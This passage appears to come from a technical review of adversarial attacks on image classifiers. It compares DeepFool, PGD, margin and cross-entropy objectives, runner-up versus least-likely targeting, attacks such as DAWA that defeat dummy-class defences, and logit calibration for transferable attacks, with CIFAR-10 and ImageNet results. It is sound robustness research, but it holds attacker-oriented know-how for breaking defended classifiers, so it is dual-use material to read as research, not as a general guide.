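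On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 12% for FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images. This comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM takes only one step and changes every pixel by the same amount, which makes its perturbation long by this measure. An older attack that also minimises Euclidean length needed 2.4%, but it took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool. These figures don't show how much DeepFool gains from comparing classes.

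Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that their method, DeepFool, is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. It is still a useful check on whether the runner-up is the right target. In the earlier experiment with scene photographs, DeepFool ended in a class other than the runner-up about a third of the time.

The remedy is to try several targets. DeepFool does this at every step, but it needs a gradient for each class, or 1,000 gradients per step on ImageNet. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) therefore lists the number of classes to test against as one of the attack's settings.

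An attacker using PGD could estimate the distances once, at the unaltered input, and only for the ten highest-ranked wrong classes. This takes eleven backward passes (one for each of these classes and one for the predicted class), about a tenth of the computation of a 100-step run. The attacker can then target the two or three classes with the smallest estimates. The estimates may be poor where the boundaries curve, so it makes sense to keep the runner-up among the targets.

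The margin loss has the same weakness, because it compares the logits but not how fast they change. In the first example, an attack using this loss starts towards the runner-up and switches to the third class only if that class's logit overtakes the runner-up's. This never happens if the steps towards the runner-up leave the third logit unchanged.

### A wrong prediction with the right answer in second place

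When the classifier is already wrong, the runner-up may be the true class, and a successful attack then corrects the mistake. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 inputs right, and the true class ranks second for 120 of the other 200. The attack moves every input to its runner-up:

| Inputs | Number | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 800 | Right | Wrong |
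| Prediction wrong, true class second | 120 | Wrong | Right |
| Prediction wrong, true class lower | 80 | Wrong | Wrong |

The flip rate is 100%, yet the classifier is right on 12% of the attacked inputs. Strict robust accuracy is still 0%, because it also requires the classifier to be right on the unaltered input. The 12% matters to an adversary who submits the altered inputs and wants errors.

An attacker without true labels can't leave out the inputs that the classifier gets wrong from the start, as an evaluator with true labels can. Kurakin and colleagues left them out when they tested whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of adversarial images that the classifier gets right again after such a transformation, counting only images that it got right before the attack and wrong after it.

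Attacking every input may still be the best policy. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies for every class, the chance of an error is 1 − p_1 when an input is left alone and 1 − p_2, which is larger, when it is moved to the runner-up. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40, the attack raises the chance of an error from 45% to 60%. With logits of 20, 2 and −5, it raises the chance from almost zero to almost one.

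If the classifier's near-certainty is justified, targeting the runner-up is therefore least likely to correct a prediction in the cases where it is most useful. But a classifier that is overconfident in the strict sense may be almost certain and wrong, with the true class in second place, and this can't be detected from its output.

Attackers can reduce the problem by targeting a lower-ranked class. If the true class ranks third for 30 of the 200 misclassified inputs, moving every input to its third-ranked class would make the classifier right on 3% of all inputs instead of 12%. But the gap to the third class is usually larger, so some attacks that would have reached the runner-up may fail. Targeting the third class is most useful when the top two probabilities are close, because the runner-up is then most likely to be the true class.

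This problem comes from the pseudo-label, so it affects every attack that pushes an input away from the predicted class. It affects the margin loss as much as the runner-up's cross-entropy, because both usually push the input toward the same class.

### Dummy classes that absorb the attack

With some defences, the system gives the same answer even if the runner-up class overtakes the top one. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) doubles the number of outputs by adding a dummy class for each real one. If the largest logit belongs to "dummy cat", the system answers "cat".

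Their reason is that ordinary adversarial training may set a network too hard a goal by requiring it to put an image and its attacked version in the same class. They compared four such training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that, for more than 80% of the test images, the networks either all withstood the attack or all failed. They took this as a sign that the shared training goal was at fault.

The paper's own method, DUCAT, trains the network to put attacked cat photographs in the "dummy cat" class. The label for each unaltered cat photograph puts a weight of 0.75 on "cat" and 0.25 on "dummy cat". Adding DUCAT to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.92% to 88.81%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

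These training labels practically guarantee that the twin is the runner-up. A network that fitted them exactly would give an unaltered cat photograph probabilities of 0.75 for "cat", 0.25 for "dummy cat" and zero for every other class. The gap between the top two logits would be only ln 3, or about 1.1, so an attack targeting the runner-up can easily make its logit the largest without changing the system's answer.

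Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, start from the condition for a real success. With K real classes and the twin of class y numbered y + K, some other logit has to exceed both:

max_(i≠y, y+K) z_i > max(z_y, z_(y+K))

Their attack, DAWA, raises the cross-entropies of the true class and its twin together:

α · L(x, y) + (1 − α) · L(x, y + K), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_(y+K))))

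The larger of the two logits gets more weight. Against the first network in the table below, the attack was strongest when c was about 2. At that value, the real class gets 88% of the weight if its logit is larger by 1. DAWA rescales the logits as MIFPE does before computing the cross-entropies.

The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. MART and Cons-AT are variants of adversarial training. The cross-entropy, margin and DAWA columns show results for 100-step attacks, and the last column shows results for a 1,000-step version of DAWA that also tries individual target classes.

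| Training, with DUCAT | Unaltered | Cross-entropy | Margin | AutoAttack | DAWA | DAWA, several targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 88.81% | 62.71% | 73.03% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 57.81% | 58.23% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Cons-AT | 89.51% | 63.80% | 74.90% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

Against the first network, DAWA beat AutoAttack's result after three steps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, networks trained with the same three methods but without dummy classes kept 46.70% to 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. The networks with dummy classes are therefore 7 to 17 points less robust than those they were meant to improve on, although they are more accurate on unaltered images.

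The exact figures are uncertain. The scores for cross-entropy and AutoAttack are identical to Wang and colleagues', which suggests that Yu, Feng and colleagues copied them. A chart in their paper also gives different scores for the first network: 56.80% for AutoAttack, 35.60% for DAWA and 26.42% for the version with several targets. Both sets of scores show a large overestimate.

**Dummy classes weaken margin-loss attacks even more than cross-entropy attacks.** On two of the three networks, accuracy was 10 to 11 points higher under the margin loss than under the untargeted cross-entropy. The largest other logit belongs to the dummy twin, so the margin loss keeps pushing the image deeper into that class. The cross-entropy also pushes towards the twin, but it gives some weight to the genuinely different classes.

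An attacker can adapt the runner-up method by ranking the system's answers instead of the network's outputs, and targeting the highest output that leads to a different answer. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, "dummy cat" 0.23, "dog" 0.05 and "dummy dog" 0.02. These are the directions in which two objectives push the logits:

| Objective | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Dummy dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
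| Margin loss with the label "cat" | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the cross-entropy of "dog" | −0.70 | −0.23 | +0.95 | −0.02 |

With "dog" as the target, the cross-entropy lowers both "cat" and its twin without special weighting. Yu, Feng and colleagues didn't test this simpler version, so we don't know how it compares with DAWA.

The attack should also check the system's answer after each step, because that answer may stay the same when a different logit becomes the largest. The conversion from dummy to real classes happens outside the network, so an attacker who has only the weights may have to infer it. Having twice as many outputs as possible answers would be a strong clue that some outputs are dummy classes.

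### Near-synonyms and the least likely class

Ordinary datasets also contain pairs of classes so similar that swapping them does little harm. The flip rate counts a swap of two dog breeds as a full success, but an application that only needs to find dogs still works. The least-likely-class attack of Kurakin and colleagues avoids such mild errors, and even with a small ε it made an undefended Inception v3 misclassify most ImageNet images.

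Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, measured how far different objectives move an image through the ranking of classes. They attacked a ResNet-50 with 1,000 images in ImageNet's classes, using true labels, 20 steps and ε = 16/255. Besides the familiar objectives, they tested one of their own, the relative cross-entropy. It is the label's cross-entropy minus the average cross-entropy of all K classes. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials cancels, which leaves

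R(x, y) = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_K)/K − z_y

Each attack fooled the network on at least 99.2% of the images. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is the class with the largest logit and 1,000 the class with the smallest:

| Objective | Rank of the new class before the attack | Rank of the true class after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 21 | 391 |
| Cross-entropy of the true class | 160 | 753 |
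| Cross-entropy of the least likely class | 889 | 491 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 571 | 1,000 |

The margin loss produced the mildest errors by both measures. Its average rank was 21, so the images didn't all end in the runner-up class, which would have given an average of about 2. The attack may have pushed some of them further after the prediction first changed, and a few images ending far down the ranking would be enough to raise the average. Rank is only a rough guide to similarity in meaning, since a class in 21st place could still be another dog.

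Targeting the least likely class gives the most distant new label, but it leaves the true class higher in the ranking than the relative cross-entropy does. Which result is worse for the victim depends on how they use the ranking. For example, a system that shows its five best guesses might still include the true class after a mild attack.

The relative cross-entropy also suits an attacker without true labels, because it needs only a pseudo-label and its gradient doesn't shrink when the model is confident. For the logits 20, 2 and −5, it pushes the predicted class down with a weight of 0.67 and each of the others up with 0.33. These weights stay the same at every confidence, but they don't take into account which boundary is nearest. Zhang and colleagues concede that the attack can progress more slowly in its first few steps.

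That drawback could be serious under a tight limit. ResNet-50 was undefended, and 16/255 is four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet. Against a robust network, an attack aimed at the least likely class may never reach it, while one aimed at the runner-up might have caused at least a small error.

A compromise is to group the classes by meaning and target the highest-ranked class outside the predicted class's group. If a photograph's top four classes are husky, malamute, wolf and sledge, and only mistaking the animal for an object would do harm, the target should be sledge. The attacker has to decide which mistakes are harmful, since the logits don't contain that information. The margin loss can use the same groups by taking its maximum only over classes outside the predicted class's group.

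### Past the boundary of another model

To fool a different model, a perturbation may have to go well past the surrogate's boundary, where the gradient of the runner-up's cross-entropy fades.

In 2023, *Logit Margin Matters* tracked 50 images through targeted attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the target logit's lead over the other classes levelled off at around 10, after which the leading logits fell together. When the target leads a single rival by 10, the gradient's total weight is only 0.000045.

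The study attributes the standstill to the vanishing gradient, but the gradient's size is unlikely to be the whole cause. The attacks used sign steps, which ignore size, and a lead of 10 is well below the 16.6 at which single precision starts to round the target's entry to zero. The gradient's direction probably matters too. At the original scale, nearly all of the downward push on rival logits falls on the one or two strongest. Dividing the logits by a constant spreads that push over many classes.

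*Logit Margin Matters* tests three remedies, which it calls logit calibration:

- The first divides all the logits by a constant T, such as 5 or 10. With a very large T, the attack becomes almost the same as raising the target's logit alone.
- Another divides them at every step by the current gap between the largest two. Once the target leads, its probability can't exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, so at least 27% of the total weight remains.
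- The last replaces the cross-entropy with the angle between the image's features and the target class's weights in the final layer.

Dividing the logits by 5 helps mainly in long attacks. With ε = 16/255, perturbations from the ResNet-50 made a DenseNet-121 predict the chosen target in 27.0% of cases after 20 steps with plain cross-entropy, and in 33.3% with the divided logits. After 300 steps, the rates were 42.7% and 77.8%. But the choice of surrogate can matter more than the objective. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, no objective exceeded 3.3% against any of the three victims.

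Another experiment varied the target's original rank, again from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The table gives the share of images for which the victim predicted the target:

| Objective | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 7.0% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 77.1% | 58.8% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by the gap | 87.4% | 81.7% | 61.3% | 23.0% |
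| Target's logit alone | 83.7% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 52.4% |

The runner-up was the easiest target for every objective and gained the least from calibration. Dividing the logits by 5 added 14 points for the runner-up and 52 for the least likely class. The fading gradient is therefore less of a problem for an attacker who targets the runner-up than for one who follows the advice to target the least likely class.

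These success rates count only cases where the victim predicts the exact target. Causing any error is much easier. In Zhang and colleagues' tests between the same two networks, with three common techniques to improve transfer, attacks using targeted cross-entropy reached their target in 38.2% of cases. Untargeted attacks changed the prediction in 99.3% of cases with cross-entropy, 98.1% with the margin loss and 99.2% with the relative cross-entropy.

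The ordinary margin loss keeps its full weight on both sides of the boundary, so its gradient doesn't fade. Versions with a cut-off have zero gradient once the lead reaches κ, so an attacker should set κ high for a transferred attack. But the margin loss doesn't always transfer best. Against Inception-v3, it succeeded in 76.8% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the untargeted cross-entropy and 83.0% for the relative cross-entropy. All the networks in these comparisons date from before 2018, and the rates may be quite different for current models.
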